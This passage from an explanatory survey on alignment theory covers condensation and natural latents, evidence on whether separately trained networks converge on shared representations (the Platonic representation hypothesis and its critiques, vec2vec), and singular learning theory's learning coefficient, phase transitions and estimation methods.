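Eisenstat proved that two good condensations of the same givens must roughly correspond. If both are perfect, then for any set of givens, the latents whose tags include that whole set in one condensation must determine those in the other, and vice versa. In the diary example, everyone who condenses perfectly must file the information about rain under all three diaries, but they needn't record the power cut in the same form. For the shared street, a second clerk might record whether exactly one of the rain and the power cut happened. Combined with the rain record, this is enough to work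 out whether there was a power cut, so the clerks' two notebooks together contain the same information even though their street notebooks differ.

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, showed that any natural latent yields a simple condensation, with the latent at the top and the original observations beneath it, but with twice the error. Conversely, a good condensation yields natural latents of the lenient kind for any subset of the givens. It yields the strict kind only if no smaller group within the subset shares something extra, as the two neighbours do. They also showed that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's.

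Condensation is therefore the more general theory of how concepts fit together, but it separates concepts only when they concern different sets of givens. A gear's speed and temperature would go in the same notebook if the givens were patches of the gear. Adding a thermometer beside the gear would separate them, because it reveals the temperature and not the speed.

According to Demski, Eisenstat also differs from Wentworth philosophically. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory suggests too strongly that there is one correct way to represent the world, and prefers to speak of what different agents have in common. Demski observes that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, apart from differences of form.

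The two theories also share weaknesses. Eisenstat's ignores the amount of computation required, so a clerk with the right notebooks may still need years to work out an answer. Perfect condensations are also often impossible. For the noisy copy, if the clerk files the bits separately, a request for both takes 2 bits instead of 1.47. If the clerk files X₁ under both, a request for X₂ alone takes 1.47 bits instead of 1. The excess, 0.53 or 0.47 bits, equals the error that prevented an exact natural latent.

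In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat tries to relax the requirements. His "almost perfect" condensations let a latent depend on a large enough group of givens instead of on every single one, which is close to what the dog example requires. If the latents also differ enough in scale, he expects them to match one to one.

Eisenstat admits that his main example is artificial: each observation is a sum of rolls of several biased dice. In a picture, the shape of a tree and the shape of a branch may be too close in scale to separate, and he has reasons to think that the colours of many real scenes have no almost perfect condensation. He also considers a random walk that two people summarize by recording its position at different moments. Their summaries don't match item by item, but a few items from one nearly determine each item in the other. If real concepts are like that,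 translation between minds would be possible but rarely word for word.

### From the theorems to trained networks

Condensation at least gives researchers a score they can calculate for a real network. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) calculated it for features from small language models, including GPT-2 small, by working out how many bits the features would save a clerk answering questions about short texts. Kirchner compared three ways of extracting features from a network's activations: sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions of which only a few are active at once; principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most; and random directions, as a control.

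On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score, and the other methods scored much lower. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, by a smaller margin. Its top feature there was active on the phrase "once upon a time there was a".

Principal component analysis scored best on a task in which the model had to recognize a repeated word from a list of 50. A choice among 50 words contains 5.6 bits, and Kirchner allowed each method four yes-or-no features. The autoencoder's four features each detected one particular word, which together captures about 0.6 bits. Four features that each cover a fifth of the list can capture up to 2.9 bits. Kirchner infers that a method scores higher when its assumptions suit the concepts in the data. That could help researchers choose between methods, but as Kirchner acknowledges,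 it isn't evidence that two good representations will agree, which is the subject of Eisenstat's theorem.

To apply Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to a pair of networks, a researcher would have to show that several of its assumptions hold. One is that both networks give the same probabilities to the observations in question. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy but requires this agreement to be exact, and networks with different training data or different abilities don't meet that requirement. The probabilities given by a person and a language model differ even more.

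The observations must also have a natural latent, at least approximately, with errors small enough for the bound to be useful. The second network must use a latent that accounts for the whole relationship between the observations. For example, a network that predicts one half of an image directly from the other might not use a separate variable for what the two halves have in common.

Only measurements on real networks and data can settle whether these conditions hold. For condensation, Kirchner suggests a fairly simple test, which is to train two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether their best features agree as the theorem predicts.

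## Do separately trained networks learn the same concepts?

Kirchner's proposed check would compare two decompositions of a single network, but the convergence claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis is about different networks, and ultimately different kinds of mind. Most of the evidence on that claim comes from machine learning researchers who were not testing Wentworth's theory. Since 2024 they have mainly debated a similar idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis.

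### Comparing two networks

Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs produce similar activations within each one. They can't compare the activations number by number, because one network may represent an image with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the order of the numbers is arbitrary.

Suppose two vision networks process photographs of a dog, a wolf, a cat, a sledge and a lorry. In the first network, the activations closest to the dog's are the wolf's and the cat's. In the second, they are the wolf's and the sledge's, perhaps because all three photographs show snow. The networks share one of the dog's two nearest neighbours, so the dog scores 0.5. The average over all the photographs is the mutual nearest-neighbour score,

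m = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

where n is the number of inputs, k is the number of neighbours, and N_A(i) is the set of k inputs nearest to input i in network A. A score of 1 means that the networks agree on every neighbour, and unrelated networks score about k/(n − 1) by chance. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give one a picture and the other its caption, and count the pair as a single input.

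The main alternative is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. It makes a table for each network of the similarities between all pairs of inputs, subtracts the averages, and measures how closely the two tables match on a scale from 0 to 1. CKA is stricter in one respect, because two networks with the same nearest neighbours for the dog will still score lower if the similarity between a dog and a lorry differs between them.

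### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The paper compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on a range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weaker models varied more.

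Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16, which means the models shared an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours among 1,024 images, where chance would give 0.1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They defended the switch to neighbours by arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

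One of their explanations for convergence resembles a selection theorem. As networks are trained on more tasks, fewer representations work well enough for all of them, so the networks have less room to differ. They also expected larger networks to be better at finding the best representation and more likely to learn simple ones.

Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn which things occur together. Suppose snow and sledges occur together eight times as often as they would by chance. The logarithm of this ratio,

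log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

is three bits, and certain idealized networks learn to make the similarity between a and b equal to it, apart from a constant. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one caption, and neither lost any information, the ratio would be the same in pictures as in text. A vision network and a language network would then learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and captions lose information. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. In a preliminary test, they found that longer, more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models, as one would expect if missing information were part of what limits that agreement.

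### Does the agreement survive stricter measurement?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Wider models represent each input with more numbers, which raises the CKA score even between unrelated sets of random numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to try, which raises the best score expected by chance.

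Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If 95 percent of the shuffled scores fall below 0.4, a real score of 0.5 is corrected to (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

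In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be any other vehicles present. Among millions, its neighbours in a vision model can be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the language-vision score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models with the same kind of input kept much higher scores, between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The language-vision score remained stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to one percent of its size.

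They also checked whether the original trend continued in newer language models. It did not continue on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones worse than a simple average would have. It partly continued on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction.

Koepke and colleagues broke the models' similarities down into separate patterns, strongest first, to see what the models do share. With only the three strongest patterns, language and vision models agreed at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but with all the patterns, agreement fell to 0.55. Models of the same kind agreed on the weaker patterns, so those patterns were not noise.

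This is a problem for the claim that models are approaching one complete representation of reality, but less of a problem for Wentworth, who claims only that different minds share compact summaries. Two people can share the concept of a car and disagree about which two cars are most alike. The finding that a few patterns account for most of the agreement even fits the idea that shared concepts are compact. But it doesn't establish abstractability, because it measures how much two networks have in common rather than how much information the world carries over a distance.

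In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They showed that the measures form an ordering in which agreement on a stricter measure implies agreement on certain weaker ones, so the same pair of models can pass one test and fail another. On their account, enlarging the collection partly changes the test. An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 16,000 than in one of 256, so the larger collection tests agreement about finer differences.

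Shi and colleagues also disputed Gröger and colleagues' correction. The amount it subtracts for chance depends mainly on whichever layer has the highest chance score, which need not be the layer where the models really match. If the chance score grows faster with model size than the real one, the correction can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the real score grew faster, it barely changed the correlation. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they studied. They concluded that whether networks converge on overall structure "remains open".

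Their results give other reasons for caution. Two of the four families had only three model sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Huh and colleagues' procedure also clips extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for one family, using the middle layers, the correlation between model size and the neighbour score changed from 0.84 to −0.92, and the CKA trend also reversed. A trend that depends this much on data preparation is weak evidence for a claim about reality.

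Another measure has not settled the matter. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares minimum spanning trees. These trees connect all the inputs with the shortest total length of links, so the paper interprets agreement between them as evidence of shared structure across the whole representation. Shi and colleagues proved that every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. They found that these links made up about 88 percent of those that vision and language models shared, so most of the apparent global agreement was again agreement about nearest neighbours.

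### Translating between text models

If two networks organize their inputs in the same way, we should be able to translate between their representations. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines and similar tools use to represent the meaning of a passage. They gave their system, vec2vec, a million embeddings from each of two models. The two sets came from different texts, so no passage appeared in both.

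The method trains a translator to map embeddings from one space to the other through a shared intermediate space. It also trains a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and trains the translator to make them hard to tell apart. Translating an embedding into the other space and back must return roughly the original, and embeddings that were close together must stay close. These requirements don't include any information about which embeddings correspond, so the translator can succeed only if the two spaces have a similar shape.

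Jha and colleagues tested it by translating an embedding and finding the nearest of 8,192 genuine ones. When they translated from Granite to GTR, two models with different architectures, the nearest was the correct one 99 percent of the time. Without translation, the correct one ranked no better than chance. Some of the other scores are less impressive than they look, because several of the models were built on the same earlier model, BERT, and for these pairs the untranslated embeddings already matched almost perfectly.

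The translator was trained on questions and Wikipedia answers, and it worked worse on unfamiliar text. On medical records, the match fell to 60 percent when translating from Granite to GTR, and to 1 percent when translating from GTR to another model, E5. Jha and colleagues also limited their claim to networks with the same objective and the same kind of input, so the result doesn't show that language and vision models share a structure.

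This is still the strongest evidence for convergence among text models. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, whereas Jha and colleagues found one. Someone who steals a database of embeddings could use vec2vec to learn about the documents behind them. But the method translates embeddings of whole passages, so it doesn't show that the models divide the meaning of a passage into the same concepts.

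### Matching individual features

In 2020 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their evidence was that several vision models had developed detectors for edges and curves. Huh and colleagues cite later work on "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models.

Finding edge detectors in many networks is only weak evidence that networks learn the same concepts. Edge detectors are close to the mathematically best way to encode small patches of an image, so different networks are likely to learn them anyway. Concepts such as "dog" depend more on the training data, and there is less evidence that networks share them. Selection may also make convergence look more common than it is, because researchers look for units they easily recognize, such as curve detectors.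 The same vision models also contain single units that respond to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, but researchers have little reason to expect that combination in other networks.

Sparse autoencoders allow a more systematic comparison, because researchers can extract features from each network and match them. But *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explains that such methods assume the underlying representation is sparse. If it isn't, features could match because the method forced both networks into the same form. Features could also fail to match because the method can split the same network into different features on different runs, so Kirchner's check on a single network should come first.

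### The same outputs from different insides

Huh and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that networks with similar outputs have similar internal activations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues dispute the general optimism behind such arguments. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are "fractured", with one idea handled in several disconnected places, and "entangled", with behaviours that ought to be independent affecting each other. For example, a network that draws faces might store the two eyes separately, so that enlarging both takes two changes, and one of those changes might also move the mouth. This network could still draw faces as well as a well-organized one.

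A comparison on ordinary inputs might not reveal the disorder. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this problem as a gap between observation and intervention, since two representations can be equivalent in everything one observes and still respond differently when changed. High similarity scores are therefore not enough to support the convergence claim. An auditor who finds "honesty" in one network and edits it needs to know that the same edit will have the same effect in another.

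Shi and colleagues give a simple example of how networks can produce identical outputs from different representations. A linear autoencoder compresses an input x into Ex and reconstructs it as WEx, where E and W are tables of adjustable numbers. Doubling every number in one row of E and halving the corresponding column of W leaves the output unchanged but alters the distances between the inputs' internal representations. More generally, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix V. The loss is therefore the same for every V, so the data can't determine which one the network learns.

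In Shi and colleagues' experiment, pairs of autoencoders trained by plain gradient descent failed to agree on neighbours in all 48 comparisons at every finite amount of data, and each autoencoder retained a trace of its random starting point. When they added weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, the pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. So the representation depended on an ordinary detail of training as well as on the world. But in a test of more realistic networks, all 96 pairs of small image classifiers trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

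### Comparing networks with people

Huh and colleagues report one test of human-compatibility, the claim that the shared summaries are the concepts people use, which the comparisons above don't address. They estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and compared the result with colour similarities in language models trained only on text. Both sets of similarities resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. They also cite earlier experiments in which vision models' measures of similarity agreed with people's judgements, even though nobody had trained the models to imitate human perception.

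Strikingly, text alone is enough to recover the arrangement of colours. But colour is a poor choice for showing that a concept is independent of human perception. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and writers describe what they see with those eyes.

Researchers have also compared networks with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from the Platonic hypothesis that if certain factors push models towards an ideal representation that brains share, each factor should also make models more like brains. This is a better test than looking for some resemblance, because the prediction could fail for each factor separately. A positive result would still leave the cause uncertain because, as Huh and colleagues concede, AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if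 other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### A shared world or shared data?

The same uncertainty affects the evidence on convergence. People wrote the text that language models learn from. They also took the photographs, usually of things they had words for, and wrote captions naming those things. Two networks could represent dogs similarly because the world makes "dog" a useful concept for any mind, or because both learned from data made by people who already had the concept. The second explanation also predicts what Koepke and colleagues found, since a caption usually gives an object's category and leaves out most of its details.

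A defender can reply that people must have got their concepts from somewhere, most obviously from the structure of the world. That may be true, but it assumes human-compatibility, one of the claims in question. Another reply is that convergence should appear in the limit, as developers add satellite images, medical scans and protein structures to the training data. A critic writing in 2026 answered that people also designed the instruments and decided what to record, so more such data would broaden the human point of view but not remove it. Taken to its conclusion, that objection would rule out any evidence people could collect. It would be more useful to reduce the human influence and see whether the agreement declines, as Wentworth's original convergence experiment would do in a simulated environment.

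The same critic doubted that physics offers a single best description of the world. A gas has a temperature only for an observer who ignores individual molecules, and different theories apply at different scales. Wentworth's argument that chaos destroys the details for every observer partly answers this, but it depends on how long the observer waits. A being that lived for a nanosecond, about the time of a few collisions, could still use the velocities of individual molecules. The critic accepted that strong convergence might hold at the scales people care about. This is a weaker claim than convergence across every possible mind, but it would be enough for most of what alignment researchers want.

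Philosophers' objections go further. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations are aligned but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence using a probability distribution over events, and the paper points out that a distribution is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about. Two networks that both place huskies next to wolves get the same score whether they both have a concept of dog-like animals or are both detecting snow.

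### What would count against the hypothesis?

In 2024 another critic argued that defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis may be able to explain away every failure. If a system with a black-and-white camera doesn't learn the concept of blue, they can blame the camera. If someone lacks the concept of a laptop, they can say that person has never seen one. A system with unlimited memory may not need concepts at all, because it can store the right response to every situation. If the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, experience, resources and goals, it amounts to little more than the claim that similar systems are similar.

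The critic's best example is a game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. Both see the whole grid, and neither has enough memory to store a separate rule for every square. The first player will need a concept of the top half and the second will need a concept of the edge, so they form different concepts of the same world.

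One defender replied that if both played on the same board, each would have to predict the other and would therefore learn the other's concepts. This works for agents that have reason to predict each other, but it also makes the players' goals part of the world to be understood. Another defender answered more generally that an environment contains a discrete set of natural abstractions, of which narrow agents use only some, while agents capable of pursuing almost any goal need nearly all. An agent could manage without them, but only by using enormously more computation or data. On this view the two players aren't a counterexample, because each is a narrow agent with a single goal.

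Under that answer, the hypothesis predicts that concepts will cluster. Many networks trained with different goals in one environment should draw on the same limited set of concepts, and more general networks should share more of them. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if the concepts varied continuously with the goals, or if general networks overlapped no more than narrow ones. Existing studies compare networks that vary in size, ability and design, and most reduce the comparison to an average score over many inputs. That score can rise with ability whether or not the networks use a discrete set of concepts.

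The critic also suggested connecting the hypothesis to selection theorems by proving that an agent can't reliably achieve its goals unless it uses a certain set of abstractions. Richens and colleagues' theorem has this form, but it only requires a capable agent to know transition probabilities. Two agents can agree on all of these probabilities and still divide the world into different concepts.

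## What does singular learning theory say about how networks learn?

The linear autoencoder that Shi and colleagues studied can produce the same output from infinitely many parameter settings. Statisticians call such a model singular. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out how Bayesian learning behaves in singular models, and developmental interpretability rests on his results. This redundancy matters because Bayesian learning tends to favour solutions that occupy a large volume of parameter space.

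### Why neural networks are singular

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) follow Watanabe in calling a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Roughly, the second condition means that a small parameter change in any direction changes the predictions in proportion to its size. A straight-line fit, y = ax + b, is regular. Neural networks meet neither condition. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, and if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output.

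A very small network shows what follows. Suppose it multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the quantity it has to predict is pure noise, so the best prediction is always zero. Apart from a constant factor, its loss exceeds the minimum by

K(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂)².

This is zero whenever either parameter is zero. The best parameters therefore form a cross, two lines that meet at the origin.

Ordinary large-sample statistics assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single best parameter at the bottom. With n examples, the estimate's error around that point follows a bell curve whose width is proportional to 1/√n. Statisticians can then compare models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which in effect adds a complexity penalty of ½ log n for each parameter. None of this works on the cross. Moving along an arm doesn't change the loss, and at the origin the loss has no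 curvature in any direction, so formulas that divide by the curvature fail. BIC also applies the full penalty to parameters that make no difference.

### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), which gives a weight to every parameter setting w. After n examples it multiplies each weight by exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those examples. The new weights add up to Zₙ = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, and dividing them by Zₙ gives the posterior. The free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ. Taking the same integral over a single region of parameter space gives the free energy of that region, and the region with the lowest free energy has the largest share of the posterior.

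Watanabe's central result, which he restates in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), is that

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

Here w₀ is a parameter setting with the lowest expected loss on new data, λ is the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity, and O(1) stands for terms that do not grow with n. All logarithms are natural. The first term measures how badly the best solution fits the data, and λ log n penalizes complexity.

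Both λ and m describe how much room there is near the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. After n examples, a parameter setting keeps most of its weight if its excess loss is well below 1/n, and loses nearly all of it if the excess is well above 1/n. Zₙ is therefore roughly exp(−nLₙ(w₀)) times V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

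In a regular model with d parameters, the region with excess loss below ε is an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The formula then becomes nLₙ(w₀) + (d/2) log n, where the second term is the penalty BIC uses.

For the cross, let both parameters range from −1 to 1. The excess loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| < √ε, which holds on a fraction √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) of the square. So λ = 1/2 and m = 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1. With ε = 0.0001, about 5.6 percent of the square qualifies, compared with 0.008 percent for the regular loss w₁² + w₂². With 10,000 examples, the penalty is about 2.4 for the cross and 9.2 for the regular model, ignoring constants.

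Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient, or LLC, by measuring the volume only in a small ball around one minimum, w*. They describe it informally as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. With an LLC of 10, halving the permitted error shrinks the volume by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

The LLC also has an advantage over simpler measures of flatness, such as curvature. At the point (a, 0) on one arm of the cross, the curvature across the valley is 2a², so the valley's sharpness varies along the arm even though the network computes the same function throughout. The LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the arm. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates can alter the LLC.

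### Phase transitions

The loss term grows in proportion to n but the penalty only in proportion to log n, so the solution a Bayesian learner prefers can depend on how much data it has. If two solutions have equal loss, the posterior comes to favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet discuss this principle, called internal model selection, in *Patterning* (2026).

Now suppose that solution B has a λ higher than solution A's by 10, but a loss lower by 0.01. B has the lower free energy when

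0.01n > 10 log n, or n / log n > 1,000,

which happens at about n = 9,100. The change is fairly sudden. Five hundred examples before that point, the posterior favours A by about 85 to 1, and five hundred examples after it, B leads by about as much. This is a Bayesian phase transition.

The calculation ignores the constant terms. If these differed by 5 between the two solutions, the switch would move by about 560 examples. The gap in loss varies between data samples, which also moves the switch.

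Networks also often change abruptly during training, though the dataset usually stays the same while the number of steps increases. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compared these changes with Bayesian transitions in a toy network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units. Every transition they had observed in training went to a lower loss and a higher λ, so a Bayesian learner would make the same switch at some number of examples, if one ignores the constant terms. They cautioned that the formula describes the posterior only when n is large enough. The comparison is also a fairly lenient test, because gradient descent could make the same change for a different reason. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for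 Bayesian learning in small models, but its relation to stages in ordinary training is conjectural.

### How researchers estimate the LLC

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the parameters wander around w* and record how far the loss rises on average. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · [average Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)].

The average is over parameter settings w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). β controls how strongly this distribution favors settings with low loss, and γ controls how strongly it favors settings close to w*.

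Without the tether and with m = 1, the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the sampling gives it weight exp(−nβε). The average of ε under these weights is exactly λ/(nβ), which is why multiplying by nβ gives λ. With 10,000 examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 1,086. If the loss rises by 0.02 on average, the estimate of λ is about 22.

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step is

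w → w − (η/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise with variance η,

where L_B is the average loss on a small random batch of examples and η is the step size. Each sample costs about as much as one step of ordinary training.

The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). At that value, the average of nLₙ, called WBIC, matches the free energy up to and including the λ log n term. In *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022), he found that WBIC came closer than BIC to the theoretical free energy in a model with more parameters than it needed.

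The tether has a less obvious effect. Consider a direction in which the loss rises as ½hx², where x is the distance from w*. It should add ½ to λ. With the tether it adds only

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

If nβ is 1,000 and γ is 100, a direction with h = 10 adds 0.495, one with h = 0.1 adds 0.25, and one with h = 0.001 adds 0.005. A strong tether therefore makes the estimate too low by shrinking the contribution of directions with small h. If the tether is too weak, the parameters may drift into a different valley, and the estimate would no longer describe w*.

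Choosing the step size η involves a similar compromise. If η is too large, the parameters overshoot and the estimate may diverge. If it is too small, they hardly move before the program stops, and the estimate is too low. Researchers discard the early steps for this reason, but they still have to decide how many. The random choice of batches also adds noise that the formula doesn't account for. And if w* isn't a minimum, which is likely in the middle of training, the parameters may move to a nearby point with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

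Some errors would remain even with perfect sampling. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019), whose title uses another name for λ, cites Watanabe's result that the average loss includes a random term that depends on the dataset. At Watanabe's β, the resulting error in the estimate shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so going from 10,000 examples to 100 million reduces it by about 30 percent. Multiplicity also causes error. At the centre of the cross, where the true value is 0.5, a perfect sampler with no tether and no error from the data would return about 0.39 with 10,000 examples and 0.42 with a million.

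Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, because their true λ is known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. For most other networks nobody knows the true value, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar networks instead of relying on any single estimate.

### Does the theory explain why networks generalize?

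A network with 500,000 parameters can learn to recognize handwritten digits from 50,000 images and then do well on new ones. It could also have fitted those images with a function that fails on new ones, so something must make training favor functions that work on both. Some enthusiasts for singular learning theory suggested that low λ explains this. Joar Skalse argued that it does not in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023).

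His example was a learner with 15 parameters and the function

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

Given the single data point (1, 1), a sensible learner would choose a simple function. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest λ because so many parameter settings produce it, and that the learner in his example would therefore prefer this needlessly complicated function.

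The example doesn't quite work. If the data come from one of these polynomials, at many values of x, the excess loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient adds ½ to λ, even if it should be zero, as θ₂θ₃ is on the cross, so every polynomial in the model has λ = 5/2. The multiplicity is 11 for a nonzero constant and 7 for x⁴, so the theory slightly favours the simpler function. With only the point (1, 1), every solution has the same λ and multiplicity.

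Skalse's general point is still correct, as a simpler example shows. In the model f(x) = (1 − t⁵)x⁴, with one parameter t, the zero function has λ = 1/2 and x⁴ has λ = 1/10. The theory applies to this model and favours x⁴, the more complicated function. Whether low λ goes with simplicity depends on how the model's parameters map to functions. Skalse concluded that the theory cannot explain generalization without a further assumption about neural networks.

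Daniel Murfet accepted much of this in the discussion under the post. He said λ measures how much it takes to refine a nearly correct solution within a given model, not how complicated a function is in itself. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all. But he said it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize on the kinds of data people care about, and agreed that some of its popularizers had given a different impression. He saw its value in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

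Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, defended the theory more firmly. He noted that λ depends on both the prior and the relation between parameters and functions, which Skalse had written that the theory ignores. He also pointed to Watanabe's theorem that a Bayesian learner's expected excess error on new data is about λ/n, so halving λ halves the error. Both men can be right, since the theorem links λ to generalization but someone still has to show that networks have a low λ on natural data.

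One commenter sketched an argument that data generated by a smaller network should be easier to learn. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data and the learner has four. The learner can switch off the spare unit by setting its outgoing weight to zero, which leaves the incoming weights free to vary. This makes λ lower than it would be if the fourth unit were needed. Skalse objected that this assumes the world resembles a small network. The argument does assume this, but the assumption is at least specific enough to examine.

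Skalse preferred a different explanation. Random parameter settings are far more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones, and he thinks training resembles picking at random among the settings that fit the data. Another commenter replied that no simple way of turning parameters into functions can give much probability to very complicated functions, and that this is true of polynomials too. So Skalse's explanation, like the one he criticized, doesn't show what makes neural networks better than other models.

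### How much data does the theory need?

Skalse's other main complaint was that the theory describes the limit of infinite data, where older theories already guarantee good generalization. In particular, he doubted that the points where valleys cross would dominate the posterior in practice.

The cross partly supports his view. In theory, nearly all of the posterior should eventually gather around the centre. The small square in which both parameters are between −0.1 and 0.1 holds about 18 percent of the posterior with 10,000 examples and about 42 percent with a million. It would take about 10³⁹ examples to reach 90 percent. The posterior concentrates this slowly because the centre's only advantage over the arms is its multiplicity. Where two solutions differ in λ, the switch can come much sooner, as it did at 9,100 examples.

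Murfet answered that experiments have to determine how much data is enough, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in Chen and colleagues' toy network. Other defenders say that physicists routinely use similar approximations even when the relevant limit has not been reached.

Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a more serious objection, that the formula can fail even for Bayesian learning in realistic networks, because in the worst case the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A small change can also remove an exact singularity. If the best value of w₁w₂ were 0.001 instead of zero, the cross would split into two smooth curves that never meet. The theory's prediction for infinite data would then no longer reflect the crossing, although a learner with a few thousand examples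 could hardly distinguish 0.001 from zero.

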